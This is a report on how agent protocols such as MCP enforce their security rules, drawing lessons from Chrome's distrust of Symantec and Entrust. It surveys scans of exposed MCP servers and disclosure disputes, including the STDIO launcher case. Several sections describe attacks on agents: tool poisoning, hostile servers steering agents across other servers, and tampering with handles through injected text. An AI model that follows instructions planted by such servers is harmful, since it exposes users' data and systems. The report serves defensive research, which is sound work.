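In early 2017 a researcher found more certificates that Symantec should never have issued. An investigation showed that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without supervising them properly. Google put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec replied that only 127 were at issue and called Google's statements exaggerated.

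Google went ahead with withdrawing trust from Symantec's certificates in stages, to give websites time to replace them. Chrome stopped trusting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Mozilla adopted a similar plan. Symantec had already sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert.

#### Entrust

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate issuers, had had problems with Mozilla and other keepers of trusted lists since 2020, according to *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024). In March 2024 it disclosed that thousands of its certificates lacked a web address that the forum's rules required. The omission posed little danger in itself, but Entrust had knowingly kept issuing certificates with the fault. The rules allowed five days to revoke the ones in use, and Entrust was slow to do so because replacing them would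 inconvenience its customers.

People argued about Entrust's case on Mozilla's public forum, where certificate issuers have to explain their mistakes. According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024), Google concluded that Entrust's first report fell short of what Google and the community expected, and that Entrust failed to give a satisfactory answer when it got a second chance.

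On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Google first set the cut-off at the end of October, then moved it to 11 November to fit Chrome's release schedule. Visitors to a site with an Entrust certificate issued after the cut-off would see a full-page warning.

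Google limited the disruption in several ways. Certificates that Entrust had issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired. A company that used Entrust on its internal network could set its own copies of Chrome to keep trusting it. Website owners had four and a half months to choose another issuer, and Google published instructions for simulating the change in advance.

Apple stopped trusting Entrust certificates issued after 15 November, and Mozilla stopped trusting those issued after 30 November, according to DigiCert. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), expressed disappointment but wrote, "We understand what led us here." Entrust arranged to resell another issuer's certificates, and in January 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

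Entrust was a long-standing member of the CA/Browser Forum, as its spokesperson pointed out in TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system*. Membership let Entrust vote on the rules but did not protect it when it broke them.

#### Why the penalty worked

The browser makers controlled whether browsers trusted a certificate, and issuers couldn't do without that trust. A certificate that triggers a warning in Chrome is almost useless to a shop or a bank, however good its encryption is. Users didn't have to understand the dispute or change a setting.

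Browser makers could also see what issuers were doing, because Chrome and Safari expect issuers to record certificates in public logs, which independent researchers can search for faulty ones. Website operators could switch to another issuer fairly easily. If Entrust had been the only issuer, Google would have had to choose between tolerating its failures and breaking a large part of the web.

Each browser maker made its own decision. Apple and Mozilla could review the same public record as Google without agreeing to a joint boycott, which would have carried more risk under competition law.

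#### When the gatekeeper is a competitor

Google also issues website certificates, through its subsidiary Google Trust Services. When Chrome removes an issuer, that issuer's customers need a new one, and some may choose Google. In both the Symantec and Entrust cases, the issuer's failures were on the public record, and browser makers that don't sell website certificates reached the same conclusion as Google. That makes it hard to argue that Google acted only to help its own business. Such a motive would be harder to rule out if a browser maker removed an issuer over evidence that only it had seen.

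Browser makers can also overrule the forum on the content of the rules. In September 2019 Google proposed limiting new certificates to about a year, so that outdated ones would disappear sooner. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but most issuers opposed it, and it failed. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the industry had to comply.

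That was probably good for security, but it also means the forum's vote mattered only as long as the browser makers accepted it. A foundation for agents could be in the same position if it wrote the safety rules and a few assistant makers decided which to enforce.

### What MCP and A2A have now

Agent protocols have a number of tools that could make people follow rules, although their owners designed most of them for other purposes.

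| Tool | Who controls it | Does it cover security? | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP conformance tests | MCP's Conformance Testing project | Partly, including how software handles logins | Audit of the PHP SDK, August 2026 |
| A2A testing kit | The A2A project | Mainly whether software works together | No known penalty |
| MCP's SDK tiers | MCP's SDK Working Group | Yes, but only for official SDKs | PHP SDK kept in the lowest tier |
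| MCP Registry | The registry's maintainers | Malware, but not vulnerabilities | No known removal over a vulnerability |
| Deprecation policy | MCP's core maintainers, subject to a lead maintainer's veto | Yes, it can retire unsafe features | Several features deprecated, none removed |
| MCP trademark | LF Projects | No security condition | No known case about safety |
| Assistants' directories and settings | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes | No known case like Entrust's |

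#### Tests and SDK tiers

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) write its specification in English, and developers turn it into code. MCP's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* explains that, as a result, two SDKs that supposedly comply sometimes behave differently. Tests used to be written long after a change to the specification, if at all. The maintainers now require tests as part of approving new proposals, so if the core group accepted mandatory signatures, for example, someone would also have to write a test for them.

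Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* grades SDKs partly on their test results. A Tier 1 SDK must pass all applicable tests and fix critical bugs, including serious security flaws, within seven days. A Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of the tests and fix critical bugs within two weeks. Tier 3 has no minimum pass rate. The working group can demote a Tier 1 SDK that fails any existing test continuously for four weeks.

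There are four Tier 1 SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading them close to half a billion times a month. A required test for signatures would therefore change code that many developers use.

In an official audit in August 2026, the PHP SDK's server code passed all 67 tests, but its client code passed only 10 of 50. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, 38 of the 40 failures involved login. The SDK also had no stable release, which Tier 2 requires. It stayed in Tier 3, and its developers made fixing the login failures their top priority.

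The grade gave users a useful warning and the developers a clear target, but it didn't stop anyone from using the code. The 80% threshold also weights every test equally, so another SDK could fail ten of 50 tests, all of them login tests, and still meet the requirement for Tier 2.

The tiers don't apply to products built with an SDK. A company can use a Tier 1 SDK to write a server that deletes appointments without checking who made the request. It can also use an unofficial SDK, since the working group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, excludes those.

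A2A has six SDKs and an integration testing kit. Testing helps because, as Ghumare found, the SDKs don't all adopt a new version at the same time. The JavaScript SDK was ready four months after the specification. But failing a test carries no penalty unless a customer, directory or trademark owner requires a pass.

#### The registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry is a public list of servers that assistants and other directories can draw from. Publishers must prove that they control the name they use, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. This makes it harder for a stranger to list a server under a hospital's name. The registry's maintainers leave scanning the servers' code to others.

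Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, Model Context Protocol's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but not low-quality servers or "servers with security vulnerabilities". A server that exposes patient records can therefore stay in the registry if the cause is a bug rather than deliberate theft.

The official registry's maintainers have limited time for moderation and warn users to assume they do very little. They also think a central list should stay open, leaving stricter rules to other directories that copy from it. That division of work is reasonable if users know about it, but people may assume that a server in the official registry has passed an inspection.

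Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) offers no guarantee that a server in the registry is safe and bars companies from using the registry's name to imply an endorsement. Developers must also agree not to use the registry where its failure could lead to death or injury. That clause protects whoever runs the registry more than it protects patients, because it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking a hospital's server.

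Even deleting an entry has limited effect. The maintainers usually mark it as deleted but leave its details available, and other directories may then choose to remove it. The server keeps running, and anyone who knows its address can still connect.

#### Retiring an unsafe feature

Some flaws come from the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so correcting one server won't fix them. In 2026 the maintainers adopted a procedure for retiring features, set out in *Spec Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation*. They can deprecate a feature (announce its planned removal) if it creates a security or privacy risk that they can't reduce in another way. Developers normally get at least 12 months to stop using it.

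MCP's core maintainers can shorten this period to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk. The risk must be shown by a published security advisory or documented attacks, and there must be no way to fix the feature in place. Either of MCP's lead maintainers could veto the decision. The shortened period is faster than Google's process for Entrust, in which 138 days passed between the announcement and the first blocked certificates.

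Removing a feature from the specification also has much less effect than removing it from Chrome. An SDK can keep the feature for users of older versions of MCP, and a company can leave it in its own product. Tier 1 SDKs must mark a deprecated feature in their code, and they should warn developers when a program uses it. Developers who don't use an official SDK may never see the warning.

The July 2026 release deprecated several features, including one that let a server request text from the assistant's model. By then the maintainers had not removed any feature under the new policy, and the 12-month periods that began with that release won't end until July 2027. Before the policy existed, they could remove features much faster, as in June 2025, when they dropped a method of sending messages in batches one version after adding it.

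#### The name, and a certificate for people

The threat of losing the MCP name would worry a calendar company less than the threat of losing the Kubernetes name would worry a Kubernetes supplier. The supplier sells its product under the Kubernetes name, whereas the calendar company may mention MCP on a page for developers. Trademark law also generally lets the company state truthfully that its product works with MCP. A new mark for secure servers might influence such companies more if hospitals and banks asked for it before buying.

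AAIF's certification for people, the Model Context Protocol Associate, was announced in September 2026 and is a two-hour multiple-choice exam. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*, 24% of the exam covers security and governance, including permissions and risk controls. An employer can use the certificate to find engineers who understand these subjects, but it doesn't show a customer whether one of those engineers has built a safe server, or whether a manager overruled the engineer to meet a deadline.

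### Assistants as gatekeepers

The makers of popular assistants come closest to having the browser makers' power. Anthropic's terms for its directory of MCP servers require developers to accept reports of vulnerabilities and investigate them with reasonable care. Anthropic can remove a server at any time and for any reason, including security concerns. A developer that depends on Claude's users has more reason to worry about removal from this directory than about MCP's official registry.

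Other companies have their own controls. OpenAI reviews apps, which run on MCP servers, before it lists them in ChatGPT's directory, and can remove them later. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor prompts users to confirm whether they trust a new server, and employers can limit which servers their staff use.

Delisting a server has less effect than Chrome's action against Entrust did. Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code have all let users connect to servers outside these lists, sometimes after turning on an extra setting. Chrome interrupted everyone who visited a site with a newer Entrust certificate, but a user who has already connected to a server may not notice that it has been delisted.

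Evidence about agents is also harder to collect than evidence about certificates, which are fixed files in a public log. A server can behave well during a review and differently a month later, and its calls usually pass through private accounts that outside researchers can't see. Signed tool lists would at least reveal changes to a tool's description.

Replacing a bad server can be difficult too. Website owners could switch from Entrust to another certificate issuer, but a hospital's records system may have only one MCP server, made by the system's supplier. Blocking that server could cut doctors off from information they need, so an assistant maker would have good reason to allow a long transition or block only the riskiest tools.

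The conflict of interest may be worse than it was for browsers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell coding tools and other agents that compete with companies whose servers they list. A rival dropped from Claude's directory would have trouble finding out whether Anthropic removed it over security or competition, since the terms allow removal for any reason. AAIF could partly remedy this by following the browser makers' practice and running a public forum where operators explain their security failures, while each assistant maker decides separately how to respond.

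This does not address violations by the assistants themselves. The companies that make them are best placed to punish a careless server, but they could also remove the consent dialogue, and AAIF has no list of approved assistants from which it could drop one that breaks the rules.

### What an operator who ignores the rules would lose

Suppose the company behind an appointments server lets strangers log in too easily and changes its tools' descriptions after hospitals have approved them. The company knows about both problems and has decided not to fix them.

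A company whose server broke MCP's rules wouldn't lose an SDK grade, because MCP doesn't grade servers. The server would stay in the official registry as long as it worked and wasn't malicious, and the company could still tell customers that its product supports MCP. If the server relied on a deprecated feature, most assistants would probably support that feature until at least July 2027. Anthropic might remove the server from Claude's directory, which would make it harder for new customers to find, but existing customers could stay connected unless Anthropic also blocked the server in Claude.

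The operator would lose much more by breaking compatibility. If it garbled the format of its replies, customers would complain the same day.

A hospital can block an MCP server on its own network. The July 2026 version of MCP made this easier by requiring web requests to name the tool in a header, a short label at the front of the message. A gateway, which inspects traffic between the hospital and outside services, can then block a particular tool without reading the rest of the message. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the same release moved more of the security work from the protocol to the companies that deploy it.

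A large hospital may have a security team that can do this work, but a small clinic probably doesn't. If the large hospital blocks the server, the operator loses one customer, and MCP's rules don't require anyone to tell the clinic why.

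## What scans and tests of deployed agent servers found

MCP's maintainers have added to the protocol's login rules in every revision since its launch but have never required servers to have a login. In the largest scan of live servers, published in May 2026, 41% had none. Nobody appears to have compared the security of the same servers before and after a revision, so the effect of the rules is largely unknown. The closest evidence shows that most servers are slow to adopt new versions of MCP.

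### The login rules, revision by revision

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without login rules. Developers mainly ran servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system already controls who can start a program. A server on the web needs more protection because anyone who knows its address can send it a request.

In March 2025 the maintainers added rules based on OAuth 2.1, a system that lets a program use someone's account without learning her password. In the calendar example, the assistant sends the user to a login page, where she logs in and approves access. The assistant then receives a token, a string that works as a temporary key, and attaches it to each request it makes.

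| Revision | What the maintainers added | Risk it addresses | Mandatory or recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with a check (called PKCE) that the program collecting a token is the one that started the login | Strangers using the tools, or intercepting a login and completing it themselves | The check is mandatory for assistants that use OAuth |
| June 2025 | Tokens that work with only one server | A malicious server collecting a user's token and using it elsewhere | Mandatory for servers and assistants that use OAuth |
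| November 2025 | A way for an assistant to identify itself by a web address that holds its details | Open registration, through which strangers can sign up false assistants | Recommended |
| July 2026 | A check on which login service sent a response, and separate credentials for each service | An assistant trusting a response from the wrong service, or reusing credentials there | Mandatory for assistants, but login services need not yet name themselves in their responses |

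The June 2025 revision also spared developers some difficult work. Parecki (2025), a co-author of OAuth 2.1, explained that a separate service would now handle logins and issue tokens instead of the MCP server.

All these rules apply only if a server has a login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, still describes authorisation as "OPTIONAL" and only recommends that web servers follow the rules. Some press coverage, such as SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), wrongly reported that the revision mandates OAuth 2.1. Leaving the choice open is sensible, since a server that gives out train times may not need a login. But an operator who leaves patient records open to strangers doesn't break MCP's authorisation rules either, so a conformance test would find no violation.

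### How many servers are open to strangers

Published figures for unprotected servers range from about 7% to 92%, mainly because researchers measured different things. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether live servers required a login. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers for known kinds of flaws. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of servers in the official MCP Registry.

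| Study | Servers examined | How the researchers found them | Main result | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Two search engines for internet-connected devices | 40.6% had no login | One in 100 checked wasn't really an MCP server |
| Padilla | 414 | Eleven sources, including registries and search engines | 91.8% didn't use OAuth | Scanner's error rate not reported |
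| Kraishan | 14,353 | The official registry | 9.6% seemed to expose tools to strangers, or 6.8% after correction | 44% of the findings checked by hand were false |

The scan by Zhou and colleagues is the best guide to live servers because it was large and measured something simple. The researchers started with 28,715 candidate addresses and kept those that completed an MCP handshake. Of these servers, 29% used a fixed key and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations and didn't seem to hold sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

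Some of the 91.8% of servers that Padilla found without OAuth may still require a fixed key, so fewer than nine in ten may have been open. Padilla also left out servers that rejected the first test messages, which probably excluded many of the best protected. In the one round of scanning for which Padilla gives a count, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone use their tools. Some of these tools could apparently run commands on the server's computer. Padilla confirmed 68 flaws by hand and reported them to the people responsible, but no second researcher checked this work.

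Three days after that round, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. The total number of exposed MCP services is also uncertain. Kale reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 in late April 2026, but Padilla's search of Censys data on 1 May returned about 21,000. A foundation that wanted to warn every operator about a flaw would have no reliable list of them.

### Faulty logins

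A server can require a login and still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Their tool raised 379 alerts, of which they rejected 54 after checking by hand. They also found one flaw that the tool had missed.

The 119 tested servers made up less than 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan. A server could be tested only if it let an unfamiliar assistant register itself automatically. Flaws in that kind of registration were the most common, affecting 96.6% of the 119, but a random sample of OAuth servers would probably have had fewer of these flaws.

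With automatic registration, too, developers may have followed the specification and ended up less secure. Model Context Protocol's maintainers recommended it in March 2025 so that assistants could connect to servers they had never used before. By the time of the scan, 46% of the OAuth servers offered it. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026. Developers might have adopted it without the recommendation, since assistants need some way to connect to unfamiliar servers. Still, developers are likely to adopt a recommendation faster if it saves them work than if it creates more.

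Compliance was patchier with the PKCE check, which has been mandatory for assistants since March 2025 but protects users only if the login service enforces it. Zhou and colleagues found that 85.7% of the tested servers had a flaw in a category that includes weak PKCE enforcement. The category also includes login pages that don't show users where the login result will be sent, so the share with weak PKCE enforcement may be lower.

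### What the source code shows

Kraishan's study shows how much a scanner's mistakes can distort results. The scanner found signs of exposure to strangers in 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 (71%) to be real. Multiplying 9.57% by that proportion gives the corrected figure of 6.8%. For one type of flaw, in which a server might run an attacker's commands, only 7 of 42 findings were real. The same correction reduced the share of servers with that flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%.

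The corrected exposure figure is still far below the 41% that Zhou and colleagues found. Kraishan's scanner looked for specific lines of code, such as one that switches off a login. If a developer never wrote a login, there may be no such line. Many registry servers also run on the user's own computer, where they don't need a login.

Kraishan's scanner found no server with openly malicious instructions in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. An early study by Hasan and colleagues at Queen's University, described by VentureBeat, had found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers and general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Tool poisoning may still occur, because Kraishan's scanner would miss well-disguised instructions. Kraishan also warns that scanners differ too much to compare such results directly.

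Many servers also change after people install them. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing the identifiers that a user might check. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host while its registry name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an assistant can distinguish them from hostile takeovers.

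The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether one has changed. This supports the hospital engineer's proposal that servers should sign their tool lists, although it doesn't show how often anyone exploits the gap.

A server's popularity, measured by its GitHub stars, was a poor guide to its safety. The correlation between stars and the number of problems the scanner found was 0.008, which is effectively zero. More popular servers did somewhat better once Kraishan accounted for their age and code size. AAIF gives considerable weight to adoption when it admits projects, but these results suggest that adoption is weak evidence of security.

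OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has one for MCP. The list ranks mishandled tokens and exposed secrets first, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). Kraishan found insecure handling of secrets in only 0.7% of servers, or 0.3% after correction. OWASP's ranking could still be right, because a single leaked key can do great damage, and source code doesn't show how operators handle their keys after deployment. Dhamsania also cites a comparison of OWASP's list with the NSA's guidance on MCP, which found that only two of the ten categories concern text that an agent reads and acts on. The other eight involve things like credentials and permissions, which security engineers have handled in other software for decades.

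### Defaults may matter more than rules

The exposed servers in Kraishan's study mostly had careless settings, such as accepting connections from any address. Kraishan concludes that the easiest remedy would be safer defaults in the software that developers use. Padilla similarly argues that the simplest way for developers to set up a web server, a starter tool published under MCP's name, produces one that doesn't require a login.

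A small comparison in Sohail's (2026) *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* supports this. Smithery, a hosting company, puts a login in front of every server it hosts. None of the Smithery servers in the study could be used without a login, compared with 35% of the servers hosted elsewhere. That 35% represents only seven servers, so the exact figure means little. Developers on Smithery didn't have to be more careful than anyone else, because the company required the login for them.

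MCP's maintainers could do something similar in the official SDKs by making new web servers reject unauthenticated requests unless the developer chooses to allow them. Existing servers would not change until their operators updated them, which may take a long time.

### How quickly servers adopt a new version

The July 2026 revision changed the first messages that an assistant and a server exchange, which let researchers measure this delay. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 web servers at random from the official registry. On both 24 October and 24 November, they sent each server one opening message in the old style and one in the new.

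| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Blocked without a login | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among the servers whose version the researchers could identify, the share that answered only in the old style fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Part of this fall occurred because a single hosting address stopped working, which removed 46 old-style servers from the count. The 422 old-style servers whose version was visible in both months give a better measure of change. By November, 27 of them had started to answer in the new style, and 16 of those 27 belonged to one domain.

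Even those 27 may overstate the change, because 17 of them required a login in October before answering the new greeting and may already have supported it. Excluding all servers that required a login first leaves 10 of 386, or 2.6% in a month. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, only 3 of 188 servers used the new version four weeks after its release, but the two studies are hard to compare because their methods differ.

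Some servers were much further behind. In November, 523 servers answered the old-style greeting. Of these, 120 reported a version from before June 2025, when the maintainers tied each token to a single server, including 17 that reported the original version from November 2024. The version shows how old a server's software is, but not necessarily how insecure it is. The servers all answered without a login, so some may not use tokens at all.

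These figures count all servers equally, regardless of how many users they have, so the share of requests that use the new version could be much higher. Kale reports that all four Tier 1 SDKs and a toolkit from Cloudflare supported it by the end of the first day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was reaching Claude's products.

Wang and colleagues measured versions rather than security, and began three months after the revision. No published scan seems to have tracked the security of a fixed group of servers across any revision, or across MCP's move to AAIF in December 2025. Comparing the 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues with Kraishan's 2026 study wouldn't show how security changed, because they used different scanners on different servers. The measurements would not be hard to make, since Wang and colleagues contacted all 1,000 servers in about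 six minutes in November. AAIF's board could pay researchers to record every few months whether the servers in a fixed group require logins, starting before the next revision.

### Who does the security work after July 2026

The July revision also removed sessions, which servers could use to remember an assistant from one request to the next (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). If a server now needs to remember something, such as a half-finished booking, it gives the assistant a handle, a string that identifies the stored information. The model includes the handle in its later tool calls.

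The maintainers' case is mainly practical. A company with many users runs several copies of its server. With sessions, it had to send each user back to the same copy or make the copies share their records. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that any copy can now answer any request, using ordinary web equipment. The maintainers also wanted MCP's login rules to fit more closely with the OAuth systems companies already have. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that the new checks make an assistant less likely to accept a login response from the wrong source.

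Critics object that the revision leaves more of the security work to developers. Akamai, which sells security services, acknowledged before the release that the new design would remove some old risks, including prompts that a server could start on its own, but warned that attackers might tamper with information that the assistant now holds for the server. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, raises a similar concern about handles, which appear in the conversation that the model reads, whereas the old session identifiers travelled in a message header. Text that an attacker gets into that conversation could expose a handle or substitute another, so the server has to check with every request that the sender is entitled to use the handle.

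Both sides may be right about the change. The practical benefits come with the new design, but the protection depends on each developer writing the check correctly. Many live servers lack even a login, so some developers will probably leave the check out. Nobody has yet measured how many do, and most servers in the registry still use the old version, so the critics' warning remains a prediction. The maintainers could reduce the risk by building the check into the official SDKs.

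### Attacks on agents with several servers

Logins control who can use a server, but they don't protect users who connect their assistants to a server that turns out to be hostile. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) studied this danger with 847 attack scenarios, 710 adapted from existing tests and 137 they wrote themselves. They ran the scenarios on agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Each agent received the same tools either through MCP or through direct connections. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it.

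The danger grew with the number of servers because the model reads all their output together. Text from a malicious server can therefore influence how the agent uses a legitimate one.

| Servers connected, one of them hostile | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

The 78.3% figure has since been widely quoted, sometimes with the wrong source. Dhamsania, for instance, credits it to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers had put one of the servers under an attacker's control before the test began, so the figure is not the chance that a company with five MCP servers will be attacked. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

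The most successful type of attack, at 67.2%, used the now deprecated feature that lets a server request text from the assistant's model.

Maloyan and Namiot also tested ways to stop a hostile server from influencing the others. With no barrier between servers, 61.3% of such attacks succeeded and the agents completed 94.2% of their ordinary tasks. Requiring users to approve each transfer of data between servers reduced the attack success rate to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Forbidding transfers altogether reduced attack success to 8.7%, but task completion fell to 61.8%. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily, and a foundation that required it could expect strong resistance.

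A broader test, *MCPSecBench* (2025), tried 17 types of attack on several MCP platforms, and most types succeeded on at least one. The paper concluded that the specification lacks built-in defences against some attacks, so security depends on how companies implement MCP.

Agents can also pass private data between servers without an attack, which is a safety problem rather than a security one. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested this by planting marked data and checking where it ended up. General reminders to be careful helped only modestly. Specific instructions worked much better. In the best case, they cut the rate of forbidden transfers by 98%, to 0.3%, though the benefit varied between models. The company that makes the assistant, not MCP's maintainers, writes those instructions.

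## Who acted when flaws in agent protocols were reported

In three prominent cases from 2026, most known repairs came from companies and governments whose own products were at risk. Anthropic declined to change the part of MCP blamed in one report. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) isn't known to have taken a public position on any of the three cases, although it hosts both projects involved, MCP and AGENTS.md.

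Published incidents are a skewed sample because a company's refusal to fix a flaw attracts more attention than a quiet fix within a week. Two of the three reports came from security companies that sell protection against the problems they described. The cases are therefore better evidence of who accepts responsibility in a dispute than of how well MCP's maintainers handle ordinary reports.

### Where a report about MCP goes

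Suppose the hospital engineer finds that one of MCP's SDKs leaks login tokens. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the engineer should report the flaw privately through GitHub Security Advisories, where researchers and maintainers can discuss it. The SDK's maintainers assess the report and check whether the other official SDKs have the same flaw, so that maintainers can release all the fixes together. GitHub gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

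If the specification caused the flaw, the SDK's maintainers "will discuss this with the specification maintainers". The policy's public summary sets no deadline for that discussion and gives AAIF no role in it. The Model Context Protocol project doesn't accept vulnerability reports about its reference servers, which are meant only as learning examples.

Researchers used to report flaws to Anthropic. One SDK's policy described the SDK as maintained by Anthropic and directed reports to the company's programme. Den Delimarsky, one of MCP's two lead maintainers, replaced these instructions with the GitHub procedure in *Update SECURITY.md to use GitHub Security Advisories*. Felix Billières, a security tester, had a typical experience of a company programme. He recounts in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* that Anthropic closed his report about MCP's login process because it was already tracking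 an earlier report of the same flaw.

MCP also has a Security Interest Group, which is open to anyone and separate from AAIF's security working group. According to MCP's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, the group catalogues threats, reviews proposals that affect security and helps researchers who have filed a private report reach the right maintainer. It meets for 45 minutes every two weeks.

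The group can't require anyone to act, because an interest group's output is non-binding under the Model Context Protocol project's rules. The group can define a problem, but a working group has to sponsor any resulting proposal to change the specification, and the core maintainers decide whether to accept it. If the working group's leader closes the proposal, its author can appeal to the core maintainers.

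The group's two facilitators, Delimarsky and Paul Carleton, both work for Anthropic. The other listed participants come from GitHub, the retailer Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and the chip maker Broadcom. Because both facilitators are core maintainers, the group's advice reaches people who can act on it, but the arrangement is awkward for a researcher with a complaint about Anthropic. A group that escalates a dispute should get a first response within five business days, and core maintainers may not judge disputes involving their own employers. The summary of the security policy has no similar rules for vulnerability reports.

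The charter's agenda includes the question of what should happen when a tool changes after a user has approved it. The hospital engineer's proposal for signed tool lists was meant to address this problem. The item is marked open and has no assigned lead. A related proposal for checking a server's identity before an assistant uses it had reached the draft stage.

### The command that starts a local server

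An assistant can use an MCP server on the web or start one on the user's own computer. To start a local server, it runs a command from its settings. It then exchanges messages with the new program through the operating system's standard input and output, a method MCP calls STDIO. The command can do roughly whatever the assistant could do on that computer, such as reading files.

Running the command is normal if the user chose it, but dangerous if an application lets a stranger influence it. For example, if a company's web application has a form for adding MCP servers and passes whatever a visitor enters straight to the launcher, the visitor can run programs on the company's computer.

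OX Security, which sells software for finding security flaws, found the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let developers set up their own STDIO servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers then ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. The CVE number for GPT Researcher begins with 2025, which suggests the work started before the end of that year.

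OX repeatedly recommended that Anthropic make changes, but Anthropic declined because it considered the behaviour "expected". When OX told Anthropic that it planned to publish, the company did not object. OX published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* on 15 April 2026, four months after Anthropic had donated MCP to AAIF.

#### How many systems were exposed

The announcement gave three very different measures of exposure: more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Downloads aren't a count of computers at risk, since automated systems often fetch the same software many times. The figure for public servers is close to the number that Zhou and colleagues scanned, but a publicly accessible server isn't necessarily vulnerable to this flaw, which arises in applications that let outsiders influence the launch command.

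OX didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at 200,000. The figure is almost ten times the number of exposed MCP services that Padilla found in Censys data about two weeks later. Local servers don't show up in such scans, so the true number of vulnerable systems could be higher or lower. According to mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*, six publications, including The Register and VentureBeat, repeated the figure within two days.

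The vulnerabilities in individual products are better evidence. OX Security listed ten, rating nine critical and one high. Three had patches: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. Six were marked only as reported: GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz and the code editor Windsurf. The tenth, Upsonic, was marked "Warning". OX lists Bisheng and Jaaz under the same CVE number, presumably by mistake.

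OX had a commercial interest in making the problem look large. It updated its products to detect the pattern and advertised a webinar on lessons from "Anthropic's MCP Failure". This is a reason to be careful with its estimate of 200,000, but not to doubt the flaws that developers confirmed by patching them.

#### Should the SDK refuse?

OX wanted the official SDKs to restrict what the launcher can run. It suggested either a list of permitted commands or "manifest-only execution", under which an SDK would presumably start only servers that the developer had already described in a file. Either change would reach many products through one update. Without one, each developer has to discover the danger and write a filter. OX had already made more than 30 disclosures to get individual projects fixed.

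Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* argues that whoever designed the default bears some of the blame, because the same mistake appeared in so many unrelated products. It reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also regarded the flaw as systemic.

The opposing argument is that a launcher has to run commands. The Model Context Protocol project treats this as part of the design. It says that a malicious local server can already run any code because somebody started it, and that the SDK's launcher "is not a sandbox". ARMO, another security company, argued that STDIO is no more dangerous than *git clone* or *npm install*, two common commands for downloading other people's software. Zealynx, a security vendor, paraphrased Anthropic as saying that the application that starts the server is responsible for checking the input.

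The application does have information that the SDK lacks, namely whether a command came from its own developer or from a stranger's web form. Lists of permitted commands can also fail. OX reported Upsonic because attackers could get around its list, and it also bypassed protections in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Developers often start MCP servers with general-purpose programs that can download and run other software, so a list that permits those programs doesn't restrict much.

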